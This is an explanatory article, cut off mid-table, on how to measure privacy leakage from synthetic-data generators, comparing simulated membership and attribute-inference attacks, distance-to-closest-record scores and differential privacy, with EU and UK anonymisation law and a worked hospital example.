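# Choosing privacy metrics for generative models: attacks, distance scores and differential privacy

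## What can leak from a generative model, and three ways to measure it

A generative model is a program that learns the patterns in a dataset and produces new data of the same kind, such as text, images or the rows of a table. When the dataset describes people, its owner often hopes to protect them by withholding the real records and giving outsiders artificial ones, called synthetic data, with much the same statistical patterns. *A consensus privacy metrics framework for synthetic data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) lists several such releases in health research, including Simulacrum, a synthetic set of English cancer records, and a synthetic version of Israel's registry of live births.

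Synthetic records can still reveal facts about the real people whose data trained the model. A privacy metric measures how much they reveal. No standard metric exists, and the candidates fall into three families: the success rate of simulated attacks, scores of how close the synthetic records are to the real ones, and a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Choosing among them is difficult mainly because they support different kinds of claims. Below, *generator* means the trained model, or the whole training procedure, that produces synthetic records from real ones.

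The running example is an invented hospital with 20,000 patient records. Each record has 15 columns, including age, sex, postcode, country of birth, diagnoses and treatments. The hospital trains a generator on a random half of the records, holds back the other half, and wants to publish a synthetic table of 10,000 rows. Only one of the 20,000 patients was born in Bhutan, and that patient's record is in the training half.

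### Why artificial rows carry traces of real people

The hospital's synthetic data can reveal information about patients even if no row copies a real record. Many people treat the absence of copies as proof of privacy, but Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) argue in *Position* that this confuses what the output looks like with what someone could infer from it. Each real record used to train the generator had some influence on its output, and the size of that influence determines the risk.

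One way a generator can leak is by overfitting, which means fitting its training records more closely than the population they came from. The synthetic rows then lie slightly closer to the 10,000 training patients than to the 10,000 patients held out of training. Anyone who can detect the difference can learn something about who was in the training data. In the experiments of *Synth-MIA* (2025), a testbed of attacks on table generators, the generators with better synthetic data also tended to leak more, which suggests that part of the quality came from overfitting.

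Rare values are a second route for leaks. Only one record in the training data has "Bhutan" as the country. If a synthetic row contains that value, it probably came from that patient, and the rest of the row may lean towards that patient's age and diagnoses too. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) test for such leaks by looking for information that is rare in the source data and reappears in the output. They found that these matches are often accidental. In a set of financial texts, 271 of 763 apparent leaks of personal details were what they call phantoms, matches that would have occurred just as often if the person's data had been left out of training. For example, a generator that has learned the usual form of a phone number will sometimes produce a real one by chance. Similarly, if the hospital builds its generator on a language model whose earlier training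 data included the word "Bhutan", the word alone is weak evidence that the patient's record leaked.

Then there is memorisation, where the generator stores the details of a particular record and reproduces them. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, found a way to separate it from ordinary learning. They trained generators on 1,000 people from Adult, a standard dataset of census records, and let attackers guess each person's income bracket from the other columns with the help of the synthetic data. They scored the guesses from 0 to 100, with more credit for rarer values. Then they repeated the attack on people whom the generators had never seen:

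| Generator | Score on people in the training data | Score on people outside it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthpop (statistical) | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion model) | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |

The two generators reveal the same amount about people outside the training data, because both preserve relationships such as the link between education and income, as a useful table must. TabDDPM's extra 13.5 points reflect what it reveals about the individuals it trained on. But a table of 1,000 rows is small, and size matters a great deal for this type of generator. On a diabetes dataset, the score of an attack on TabDDPM fell from 75.1 to 47.7 as the training table grew from 1,000 to 100,000 rows. The hospital's table, with 10,000 rows, is between those sizes.

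Zhao and colleagues would expect the patient from Bhutan to be more exposed than the rest, since generators model common patterns well and have little data on unusual people. Golob and colleagues found that it depends on the method. The diffusion model concentrated risk on unusual records, generators with differential privacy spread it evenly, and cell suppression, an older technique that blanks out identifying entries in real records, mostly exposed the majority. The expert panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues advises against testing only a hand-picked group of "vulnerable" people. A person with a rare country of birth may have a very common diagnosis, and in that case an attacker who finds the record gains little. The sensible course is to compute everyone's risk first and then see who has the highest.

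### Four things an attacker can gain

- *Membership* is the fact that a given person's record was in the training data. An insurer establishes from the synthetic table that a client was among the hospital's patients.
- *An attribute* is an unknown value in a person's record, deduced from values the attacker already has. A colleague who knows a patient's age, sex and postcode works out that the patient has epilepsy.
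- *Singling out* means isolating a record, or a description, that belongs to one person only. A reader of the synthetic table correctly concludes that exactly one patient was born in Bhutan.
- *A reconstructed record* is most or all of a person's row, rebuilt from a few known values. Starting from age, sex and postcode, an attacker fills in the other twelve columns and gets most of them right.

The list combines terms from two traditions. Membership comes from research on attacks against machine learning. Singling out comes from European data protection law, where an advisory body of regulators named three risks in 2014: singling out, inference (deducing an attribute) and linkability (connecting two records about the same person). Plasencia Palacios, Boudewijn and colleagues (2026) compare the two vocabularies in *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* and note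 that they do not always match. Linkability has no separate entry above because attackers mostly use it as a step in other attacks. The colleague with the age, sex and postcode, for example, is already linking outside knowledge to the table. Golob and colleagues treat attribute inference and reconstruction as a single problem that varies in how many columns the attacker has to fill in.

Membership looks like the mildest of these, and an attacker who tests for it must already have the person's data. But the harm depends on the dataset. Being in an HIV clinic's records reveals a diagnosis, though being in a general hospital's reveals little. Testing for membership cannot replace testing for reconstruction. Golob and colleagues found that the two kinds of attack rank generators almost identically but give conflicting signals for about a third of the individual records.

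### Counting an attacker's hits

The 10,000 patients in the hospital's training data are *members*. The 10,000 it held back are *non-members* and make up the *holdout set*, which serves the same purpose as the control group in a medical trial. Because the hospital split its patients at random, any systematic difference in how the two halves relate to the synthetic table must come from training.

Suppose the hospital plays attacker with a simple rule. For each of its 20,000 real records it finds the nearest synthetic row, and if the distance is below some threshold it declares the record a member. Steier, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, a review from the synthetic-data vendor Gretel, describe how to score such a rule: matches from the training half count as true positives and matches from the holdout half as false positives. Dividing by the size of each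 half gives the *true positive rate* (TPR), the share of members correctly called members, and the *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of non-members wrongly called members. With invented numbers for a loose and a strict threshold:

| Threshold | Members called members | Non-members called members | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1,200 of 10,000 | 800 of 10,000 | 12% | 8% |
| Strict | 200 of 10,000 | 10 of 10,000 | 2% | 0.1% |

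At the loose threshold, the attacker makes 2,000 accusations and 60% are correct, compared with 50% for random guessing. At the strict threshold, the attacker makes only 210 accusations, but 95% are correct.

The *AUC* is a common way to summarize an attack's performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, and it equals the area under the curve that plots TPR against FPR. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. A curve drawn with straight lines through the two rows above has an AUC of about 0.52, which is close to guessing even though 200 patients are identifiable as members with near certainty. *Synth-MIA* reports the same pattern in real generators. Even some designed for privacy let an attacker identify members at very low false positive rates, in one case 4% of a test set with no false positives. A single patient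 also has little effect on any of these figures. A correct accusation against the patient from Bhutan raises the TPR by one hundredth of a percentage point.

### At least this much, at most this much, or neither

Plasencia Palacios and colleagues sort existing privacy measures into attack simulations, formal properties such as differential privacy, and statistical indicators, which are mostly distance scores.

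An attack gives a lower bound on leakage. If the hospital's crude rule finds 200 members with 10 false positives, then anyone with the same synthetic table and candidate records can do at least as well, and a cleverer attacker may do better. A failed attack doesn't give an upper bound. *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026), which tests privacy claims about published networks, treats an attack that stays within the claimed limit as "inconclusive", never as proof that the claim holds. This is logically correct but a little strict as advice. Amin and colleagues accept that tests can only disprove safety, but they consider a failed test informative when it turns up few concrete leaks and covers the kinds of leak that worry the data holder. The bound must also allow for chance. A different draw of patients might have given five or fifteen false positives,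 so a careful auditor reports a lower confidence limit instead of the raw rate.

Differential privacy is a property of a randomised training procedure that limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. A parameter, *epsilon*, sets how tight the limit is. The resulting upper bound holds against every attack, including those not yet invented, as long as the software does what the proof assumes. But the bound can be too loose to be of much use. An epsilon of 8 allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 3,000 when one person joins or leaves the data. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), a study of the most common private training method, examines whether the true epsilon is much smaller than current theory can prove.

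The true leakage lies between what the best attack achieves and what the proof permits, and these can be very far apart. Golob and colleagues compared insiders and outsiders on six differentially private generators, at epsilons of 1 and 1,000. The gap between the two groups stayed between −0.1 and 2.1 points at both settings, which is within the noise, even though an epsilon of 1,000 guarantees almost nothing. Either these generators are too coarse to memorise anyone at any epsilon, or a better attack would find leakage. The data favour the first explanation but don't rule out the second. Pilgram and colleagues' panel concludes that data holders should still run attacks unless epsilon is close to zero.

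Suppose the hospital instead reports that the typical synthetic row lies 0.31 units from the nearest training patient. On its own, this distance score is neither a lower nor an upper bound on what an attacker could learn. A row may lie close to a patient so ordinary that the resemblance harms nobody, or it may match a patient on age and postcode but get the diagnosis wrong. The panel therefore discourages using similarity scores as stand-alone evidence, and Zhao and colleagues cite studies in which attacks succeeded although the distance scores looked fine.

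The hospital's crude attack turned a distance score into a lower bound on epsilon by adding a decision rule, a control group and a count of errors. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) examines how easily research on face images can omit this step. Several methods in this field report an "epsilon" computed from numerical summaries of the images. On artificial data with a known true epsilon, one of these numbers rose as the leak grew but was not a valid lower bound. A classifier chosen on one part of the data and tested on an untouched part did give valid lower bounds, although both results were labelled "epsilon".

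### How often anyone measures

Many published studies don't measure privacy at all. Kaabachi and colleagues reviewed 92 papers on medical synthetic data. According to a summary by Plasencia Palacios and colleagues, 78 of the papers involved synthetic data for privacy purposes and 39 measured privacy in any way, so at least half of the 78 did not measure it. Of the 39 papers that measured privacy, 15 relied solely on differential privacy or on masking the data, and 24 used at least one other method. Pilgram and colleagues report that similarity scores are the most common choice for synthetic data in general, although these scores alone put no bound on what can leak.

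Machine learning research does no better. Zhao and colleagues used an automated, rule-based search to screen papers from three leading conferences (ICML, NeurIPS and ACL) in 2024 and 2025. At ICML 2025, only a small minority of the papers that used synthetic data backed what they said about privacy with a formal guarantee or an attack. These shares are rough because the search detects only wording, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the near-universal mention of privacy at NeurIPS to its mandatory ethics statements. They also compared seven commercial tools. One vendor based its assurance on certificates for secure data handling, which do not test the synthetic data.

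## First step: fix the release, the attacker and the harm

Before the hospital computes any figure, it has to decide what it is releasing, what an attacker could use, whose risk it wants to measure and what counts as one person. Each decision changes the result, some by a lot.

### What outsiders receive

The smallest release is a single table. The hospital trains the generator, draws 10,000 rows once, deletes the generator and publishes the file. The hospital can test exactly what outsiders will see.

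If the hospital publishes ten tables from the same generator, an attacker can compare them. One row with "Bhutan" might be an accident, but the same age and diagnosis next to "Bhutan" in eight of the ten tables probably isn't. The panel convened by Pilgram and colleagues therefore recommends reporting figures for individual tables as well as the average and spread across several. If the decision concerns one file, that file's figure may matter most, since a generator that is usually safe could have produced a risky table.

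An interface that produces rows on request can reveal more than a single released dataset, because a user can keep asking and can often set conditions, such as requesting a thousand patients born in Bhutan and then a thousand more. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) argue in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* that commercial products have moved toward such interfaces. Until about 2022, vendors mostly generated one dataset and then discarded the model, whereas customers now query the model directly and retrain it. They conclude that a claim of anonymity should cover the model and everything it could produce. That seems right wherever outsiders can access the model, but it is much less pressing for a hospital that deletes the model.

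Publishing the weights is the largest release, because the attacker can generate samples without limit and inspect the model's internals, and the hospital can't take the file back. Sharing privacy scores is also a release, though a small one. Ganev and De Cristofaro point out that vendors show clients exact scores for every synthetic dataset, each computed by querying the real data.

### What the attacker can run, and what they know

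Researchers grade access to the generator as no-box, black-box or white-box, but their definitions vary. For Plasencia Palacios and colleagues, a no-box attacker has the synthetic data and perhaps some outside knowledge. A black-box attacker can also produce any number of tables and train the generator on their own data, and a white-box attacker has the full implementation as well. Ganev and De Cristofaro define black-box access as the ability to query the *trained* model, and white-box access as access to its parameters and architecture.

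The difference matters if the hospital uses open-source software and publishes one table. Under the first definition the attacker has white-box access because the code is public, but under the second they have neither black-box nor white-box access because the hospital's trained model is gone. Either way, the attacker can train copies of the generator on similar data, with and without a target person, and learn how the resulting tables differ. A privacy report based on a "no-box attacker" should therefore state whether that attacker knows the software. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues write that the conditions for black-box and white-box attacks rarely hold in practice, but a hospital that publishes a table made with a public tool should assume that an attacker can download the tool.

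Plasencia Palacios and colleagues define what the attacker already knows about people, the auxiliary information, as a set of columns *A* and a set of people *D′*, where the attacker knows the value of every column in *A* for everyone in *D′*. The columns in *A* are called *quasi-identifiers*. For the colleague who knows one patient's age, sex and postcode, *A* has three columns and *D′* has one person. An insurer might know ten columns for thousands of people.

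The attacker may or may not also know that the target is in the data. The draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's national privacy regulators, include an example. A research institute holds a table that would reveal a patient's diagnosis to anyone who knew the person's sex, birth year and partial postcode, and knew that the person was included. The institute concludes that nobody likely to obtain the table would know who was included, because it keeps the table under tight security. A hospital that publishes its table can't conclude this, since some readers will be relatives and colleagues who know about a patient's admission.

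### Why matching on every column can understate the risk

Many published metrics assume the attacker knows all the columns. This looks like the worst case, is easy to automate and spares the data holder the awkward judgement of which columns an attacker would know. Pilgram and colleagues' panel recommends that the data holder choose the quasi-identifiers instead.

The panel took part in a Delphi study, in which experts score statements anonymously, see how the others scored, and score again until the answers settle. Pilgram and colleagues drew most candidates from the editorial board of one privacy journal and the committee of one conference, and added people whom colleagues nominated. Thirteen of the twenty people they invited took part, and all of them completed the three rounds in 2024. The panel reached agreement on ten of the eleven final statements and remained uncertain about the other,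 a numerical threshold. The experts were chosen for their technical knowledge, so the panel included no patients or ethics committee members. It also leaned towards the statistical tradition of disclosure control, which has used quasi-identifiers for decades. A differently recruited panel might have voted differently.

Pilgram and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears on this recommendation. They took ten health datasets, each with 50,000 records and 20 columns, and treated each as a whole population. From each they drew 10,000 records at random to train a generator and another 10,000 as the attacker's targets. The attacker called a target a member if some synthetic row matched it on the chosen columns. They ran this attack on every possible choice of columns, 1,048,575 per dataset, and scored each run with the F1 score, which combines the share of membership claims that are correct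 with the share of members found.

On average, the score fell as the attacker matched on more columns. In all ten datasets, the highest score for a given number of columns levelled off and then dropped sharply when the attacker used all 20. This is probably because a synthetic row rarely agrees with a real one in every column, so an attacker who requires a full match finds almost nobody. The drop is a flaw in the measurement and doesn't mean people are safer when the attacker knows more, because a real attacker who knows 20 columns can ignore some of them.

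The averages are less convincing. About a fifth of the targets were members, so an attacker who labels every target a member gets an F1 of about 0.33. Matching on one common column comes close to doing this, which probably explains some of the apparent risk when the attacker matches on one or two columns.

The panel recommends trying every combination of the quasi-identifiers and reporting the highest result. Four quasi-identifiers give 15 combinations, while all 15 of the hospital's columns would give 32,767. Two of the thirteen experts disagreed with the recommendation, mainly because the choice of columns is subjective. For example, the same diagnosis column can contain both diabetes, which a patient's friends may know about, and interstitial nephropathy, a kidney disease whose name even the patient may not recognise. What outsiders can find out also changes over time. The hospital can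 reduce the problem by running the test on a short list of columns and again on a longer one, then checking whether the result changes.

### Everyone, or the people who look most exposed

Much of the attack literature selects a few records that look vulnerable, often outliers, and attacks only those. A good reason to look at the extremes is that an average can hide a few people at high risk. If 9,990 patients each have a 1% chance of exposure and ten have a 90% chance, the average is 1.1%.

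The panel's advice against hand-picked groups is consistent with this. Pilgram and colleagues note that "vulnerable" in this research can mean either that disclosure would do great harm, as with an HIV diagnosis, or that a person's values are rare. Neither is the same as being likely to suffer disclosure. That likelihood depends on the correlations in the dataset and the kind of attack.

The dispute is mostly about whether rarity predicts exposure, and the results of Golob and colleagues suggest that it does for some generators but not others. The remaining reason to attack only selected people is computation, because an attack that trains many copies of the generator for each target needs a great deal of it for 10,000 targets. A workable compromise is to run a fast attack on everybody, then a slower one on the people with the highest scores and on a random sample of the rest. The random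 sample shows whether the fast attack gave low scores to people who are exposed.

According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a dataset is anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for everyone in it, and an attack counts as successful even if it works against only one person. A low average risk therefore can't establish that a dataset is anonymous.

### Rows, people and families

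The hospital's table has one row per patient. If it had one row per admission, a patient with twelve admissions would influence the generator through twelve rows, and a test that treats each row separately would understate that patient's risk. The EDPB defines a record as all the values known to relate to the same individual, even when they span several rows of a table or several photographs of one face.

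The unit also determines how the hospital makes its holdout set. If it split admissions at random, most patients with many admissions would land in both halves. The "non-members" would then include people whose other admissions had trained the generator, and comparing the halves would miss part of the leak, so the split has to be by person. Similarly, a differential privacy guarantee worked out for one row gives much weaker protection to a person with twelve rows.

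One person is sometimes too small a unit of protection, because members of a household share an address and often a country of birth, and relatives share genes. Chatzitheodorou (2026) points out in *It's all 'relative'* that keeping a genomic dataset away from someone's relatives does not stop others from using the relatives' genetic information to identify that person. Few hospital tables contain genomes, but an inherited diagnosis in one patient's row can reveal something about a sibling who was never a patient.

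### Which population the attacker starts from

The usual example of harm from a membership attack is a dataset of HIV records, where being in the data reveals the diagnosis. Pilgram and colleagues show that the standard test doesn't match this example, because it draws both members and non-members from the same population as the training data. If that population is people with HIV, the attacker knows every target's diagnosis before the attack.

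They simulated both versions with figures from Ottawa. The training data were 1,000 people drawn at random from a population of 2,172 young people with HIV. The attacker's 1,000 targets came from the same 2,172 people in one version and from all 322,835 of the city's young people in the other. The attacker again called a target a member if a synthetic row matched, and they measured the share of accusations that were correct.

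That share was much lower when the targets came from the whole city, in large part because far fewer of them were in the training data. Among young people with HIV, 46% are in the training data, so random accusations would be right nearly half the time. In the whole city, only 0.3% are. An attacker who starts from the whole city would learn something far more harmful about each person but would be wrong far more often. An attacker who already has some reason for suspicion, such as the target's visits to a particular clinic, falls somewhere in between.

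The panel concluded that the standard test is appropriate only when an attacker can learn something new from the membership of a person from the same population as the training data. Its example is a vaccine trial that recruits from the general public, where an opponent of vaccination who learns that a neighbour took part also learns the neighbour's views on vaccination. For the HIV story, the tester has to draw the targets from the city.

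### The legal test

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, doesn't apply to anonymous data, so the hospital wants to know whether its table counts as anonymous. Under Recital 26, a passage in the law's preamble, the answer depends on the "means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The hospital therefore has to specify an attacker to answer the legal question, as it does for the technical one.

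In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, the advisory body that preceded the EDPB, named singling out, linkability and inference as criteria for judging whether data are anonymous. Taken literally, the inference criterion is very hard for a useful table to meet, because it covers any deduction of one value from others with significant probability, which is exactly what researchers want the data for.

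The EDPB's July 2026 draft revises the criteria to *No Record Isolation*, *No Linkage* and *No Inference*. Data that meet all three are anonymous. Data that fail one need further analysis and may still be anonymous. The final version will replace the 2014 opinion, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October as the end of the consultation.

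No Record Isolation rules out any unique combination of values that relates to one individual. It suits synthetic data poorly because a unique synthetic row may relate to nobody. No Inference is more suitable, and the EDPB explicitly applies it to synthetic data and AI models. An inference violates this criterion if it is specific, meaning that it concerns one identifiable person, and meaningful. A meaningful inference can affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data in question, and could not come from general knowledge or population facts. A loan dataset can still meet the criterion if a bank learns from it that people with certain attributes tend to default and applies this to a new applicant who was not in the data.

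The EDPB proposes a test for whether an inference relies on someone's data. Let *D* be the original data, *D′* the same data without any record of John Smith, and *A* the anonymisation process. If an attacker can infer a fact about Smith equally well from *A(D′)* and *A(D)*, the inference comes from the population and not from Smith's record. Differential privacy uses the same comparison.

The EDPB counts membership inference under No Inference, and gives the example of a supposedly anonymous dataset that reveals that someone belongs to a rowing club. Ganev and De Cristofaro instead match membership attacks to linkability, attribute inference to inference, and differencing attacks (which compare outputs that differ by one person's data) to singling out. A report that a table "passes linkability" therefore means little without the name of the attack.

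The draft also follows the EU Court of Justice, which held in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. A data holder can examine each possible recipient's means separately or take a simplified route that ignores the differences between recipients. For a public table, the two routes give nearly the same result because anyone may read the table. The EDPB's list of possible attackers includes neighbours, investigative journalists, unethical companies, cybercriminals and intelligence agencies, though not every assessment has to cover all of them. The EDPB warns against relying on an attacker's lack of motivation, treats contractual promises as a supplement to technical protection, and expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper.

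The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), starts from a more ordinary attacker. *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* describes a "motivated intruder" who is reasonably competent, uses the internet, libraries and public records, and asks people for information. For valuable data, the ICO accepts that the intruder may have specialist skills or break the law, so the two regulators assume similar attackers for medical records. The ICO is reviewing this guidance because UK law changed in 2025. Leiu (2026), of the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the ICO also opened a consultation in August 2026 on draft research guidance that covers synthetic data.

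Both regulators discount lucky guesses. The ICO does not treat a correct educated guess as a disclosure. In an EDPB example, an attacker infers salaries in a large organisation with confidence in only one case but cannot tell which employee that is, and the EDPB finds no violation. This affects the choice of metric, because the legal question is whether the attacker can be right about someone and have good reason to believe it. The hospital's result at the strict threshold, where 95% of the accusations were correct, comes much closer to measuring this than an AUC of 0.52 does.

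The EU's definition of personal data could change. The European Commission proposed narrowing it in November 2025, but the member states' governments agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing one, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position.

### The hospital's answers

| Decision | The hospital's choice | Consequence for testing |
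|---|---|---|
| Release | One public table of 10,000 rows; the generator is deleted after testing | Test that file, and several others from the same generator for comparison |
| Access | The table and the same open-source software | Attackers may train copies, but can't query the hospital's own model |
| Known columns | Age, sex, postcode and country of birth | 15 combinations, or 31 if the attacker also knows the diagnosis and wants the treatments |
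| People | All 10,000 in the training half | Report the worst-placed people as well as the average |
| Unit | The patient | Merge duplicate records before splitting the data |
| Harm | Learning a diagnosis or a treatment | Attribute inference is the main test |

The hospital split its patients into two halves at random, so an attacker who can tell the halves apart learns only which half each patient was in. The membership test is still worth running as a sign of memorisation, but the hospital shouldn't present its result as the chance that an insurer discovers who was a patient. Suppose the surrounding region has 400,000 residents and the insurer applies the strict rule to all of them. With the same error rates as before, the rule flags 200 people in the training data and 390 who aren't in it. About a third of the people flagged are in the training data, compared with 95% in the hospital's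 own test.

The patient from Bhutan goes through the same tests as everyone else. If only that patient is identifiable, the EDPB would have the hospital treat the whole table as personal data unless it handles the affected part separately. The hospital could replace country of birth with a broader region, or leave the patient out of the training data, and then test again.

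## Distance and similarity scores: how to compute them and what they miss

The easiest privacy check the hospital can run on its finished table is to measure how close the synthetic rows are to real patients' rows. This takes seconds and requires no simulated attacker or extra copies of the generator, which probably explains why vendors like it. *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2023) reviews what twelve synthetic-data companies published about their products. Nine used at least one of the three scores described below. The other three used filters that delete synthetic rows too close to real ones.

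### Three scores

Distance-based scores start by measuring how far apart two records are. The simplest measure is the Hamming distance, the number of columns in which the records differ. For the hospital's records, it ranges from 0 for identical rows to 15 for rows that differ in every column. Numbers such as age usually go into bins first, so that 71 and 73 can count as a match.

Let *S* be the synthetic table, *T* the 10,000 training patients and *H* the 10,000 patients in the holdout set. Let d(*a*, *b*) be the distance between two records. The *distance to closest record* (DCR) of a synthetic row *s* is the distance to its nearest training patient:

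DCR(*s*, *T*) = min d(*s*, *x*), over all *x* in *T*

The *nearest-neighbour distance ratio* (NNDR) divides that distance by the distance to the second-nearest training patient:

NNDR(*s*, *T*) = d₁ / d₂

The *identical match share* (IMS) is the proportion of synthetic rows that copy a training record exactly:

IMS(*S*, *T*) = (rows of *S* with an exact copy in *T*) / (rows of *S*)

The ratio lies between 0 and 1, and low values are a warning sign. If a synthetic row differs from one patient in a single column and from every other patient in at least eight, its ratio is at most 0.125, and it is close to a patient who has no near neighbours. A row that differs in one column from each of two patients has a ratio of 1 and probably describes a common type of patient. Steier and colleagues explain the ratio this way, but when they compare it with a holdout baseline, they mistakenly treat a *higher*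 ratio for the training data as the sign of a leak.

These scores are hard to interpret alone. A DCR of 2 is very small if patients usually differ from each other in ten columns, but unremarkable if many patients are nearly alike. Exact matches are also ambiguous, because a good synthetic table should reproduce some records that appear many times in the real data, and a generator that picked values at random would eventually produce any record. The usual tests therefore use the holdout set as a baseline.

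### Two ways to pass or fail a table

The most common test uses the 5th percentile. The hospital computes the DCR of all 10,000 synthetic rows, sorts them and takes the 500th smallest. It then does the same for the 10,000 patients in the holdout set, measuring how close each lies to a training patient. The table passes if

P₅ of DCR(*s*, *T*) over *S* ≥ P₅ of DCR(*h*, *T*) over *H*

The holdout distances show how close patients outside the training data come to the training patients by chance. The test for the distance ratio works the same way. For identical matches, the synthetic table passes if it contains no more copies of training patients than the holdout set does.

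Researchers were already using distance to closest record (DCR) in 2018, mostly without a baseline. Platzer and Reutterer (2021) proposed the share test in *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data*. For each synthetic row, the test finds the nearest training record and the nearest record in a holdout set of equal size. The score is the share of synthetic rows that are closer to the training record, with ties split evenly. If the generator learned only general patterns, the training and holdout sets are interchangeable and the share should be about 50%.

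In the hospital's case, 5,060 of the 10,000 synthetic rows (50.6%) are closer to a training patient. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10,000), or 0.5 percentage points. The result is 1.2 standard errors above one half, a gap that chance alone often produces, so the table passes.

This result is what the hospital would expect if the generator had copied 120 patients. Suppose it copied *c* patients outright and produced its other rows without any trace of individuals. Nearly all the copies and about half of the other rows would count as closer to the training data, for a total of about 5,000 + *c*/2, which is 5,060 when *c* is 120. It would take about 200 copies to push the share to 51%, two standard errors above one half. Copying the patient from Bhutan would add only 0.005 percentage points to the share.

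The identical match share would catch exact copies but miss copies with one value changed. The hospital's crude attack shows the same gap. At the strict threshold, it flagged 190 more members than non-members, but an excess of that size moves the share by just under one point at most, which the test can barely distinguish from chance. A table can therefore pass the share test even when an attack using the same distances reliably identifies 200 patients.

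Platzer and Reutterer tried the share test on seven generators and four public datasets, producing 50,000 synthetic rows each time. For comparison, they took real training rows and replaced some of the values with values from other people.

| Table tested | Share closer to training data, across four datasets |
|---|---|
| Six of the seven generators | 49.5% to 52.4% |
| synthpop (statistical) | 58.0% to 59.7% |
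| Real rows, 10% of values replaced | 94.3% to 99.4% |
| Real rows, 50% of values replaced | 59.2% to 90.1% |
| Real rows, 90% of values replaced | 49.8% to 50.8% |

The test is very good at detecting real records that have been lightly altered. Even when half of all values came from other people, the rows were still clearly closer to their original records.

Nobody has agreed on how large an excess over 50% matters. Platzer and Reutterer considered every generator except synthpop safe. Platzer worked at MOSTLY AI, a vendor whose product was among the seven and scored between 50.6% and 51.1%. With 50,000 rows the standard error is only 0.22 points, so by the hospital's arithmetic the result of 52.4% is more than ten standard errors above 50%. That overstates the certainty, because the formula treats the synthetic rows as independent, and many of them must have shared a nearest neighbour among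 the roughly 6,200 records in the training half of that dataset. Still, a vendor can make a small excess look significant by generating more rows, or insignificant by generating fewer.

Platzer and Reutterer note that a generator can't balance its score by mixing rows that are too close with ones that are too far away, since it has never seen the holdout records and can't aim for them. This is correct, but harmless rows can still dilute the score, because each one pulls the share towards 50%.

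### Choices that change the answer

A synthetic row's nearest neighbour can change with the choice of distance and scaling, even when the data stay the same. Suppose a row differs from patient P only in age, by three years, and from patient Q only in sex. With the Hamming distance and no binning, both patients are at distance 1. If the hospital instead divides age by 100 and counts a difference in sex as 1, P is at 0.03 and Q is at 1, so P is closer. If it leaves age in years, P is at 3 and Q is closer.

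The choice of distance varies. Platzer and Reutterer use the Hamming distance on binned data. Many products add a Euclidean distance for the numerical columns to a Hamming distance for the others. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues map the records into another space and use the Euclidean distance there. No choice is correct in general, and each depends on a judgement about which differences between patients matter.

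The Hamming distance takes only whole values, which causes another problem in the percentile test. If 5% of the holdout patients match a training patient exactly after binning, the baseline is 0. Every table then passes, even one made entirely of copies, because no distance is below 0.

DCR is usually measured from each synthetic row to its nearest real record. A privacy officer who wants to know how exposed each patient is can measure in the other direction, from each patient's record to its nearest synthetic row. The two directions give different results. If a hundred synthetic rows lie close to one patient's record, the usual direction produces a hundred small distances and the reverse produces one.

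Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025), in *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, measure closeness in both directions between synthetic and real data. They group the synthetic rows into clusters and pick the most central row of each. Then they count how many of these central rows lie within a set distance of a real record, and how many real records lie within that distance of a central row. They call the first measure an "attack success rate", which is misleading because it is a distance score that an outsider can't compute without the real data.

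*Percentile.* The 5th percentile is a convention, and Plasencia Palacios and colleagues use the 2nd. Any percentile above zero allows a few rows to be arbitrarily close to training records if the others are far enough away, which they often are. On Adult, the census dataset from the earlier experiments, Platzer and Reutterer found that holdout records differed from their nearest training record in 2.27 columns on average. Synthetic rows from CTGAN, a widely used neural generator, differed in 4.49. A generator that imitates real people poorly could therefore pass the test even if its output included a few hundred near-copies. The share test doesn't have this defect because it compares each row's distances to two sets of real people.

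*Size of the holdout set.* The nearest neighbour in a large set is usually closer than the nearest neighbour in a small one. With 15,000 training patients and 5,000 held out, even a harmless generator would produce rows closer to the training data than to the holdout set 75% of the time, so Platzer and Reutterer insist on equal sizes. The percentile test measures both sets of distances to the training data, so a small holdout set makes the result noisier but doesn't bias it. With 500 holdout patients, the 5th percentile depends on the 25 closest.

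### What the scores do detect

Plasencia Palacios and colleagues tested privacy measures by leaking data on purpose and checking which measures responded. They used the Adult dataset, Texas hospital records and the 1940 US census. In one experiment they added a fraction of the training records to a table of unrelated real records, raising the fraction from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. In another they overtrained generators until the error on unseen data was about twice its lowest value.

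One version of distance to closest record (DCR) counts the synthetic rows that lie closer to a training record than the 2nd percentile of distances between real records. It then rescales the count so that 0 means no detectable risk and 1 means that every synthetic row is too close.

| Table tested | Score | Adult | Texas | Census |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every training record copied | Identical matches | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
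| | DCR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RealTabFormer, trained normally | Identical matches | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | DCR | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| RealTabFormer, overtrained | Identical matches | 0.87 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
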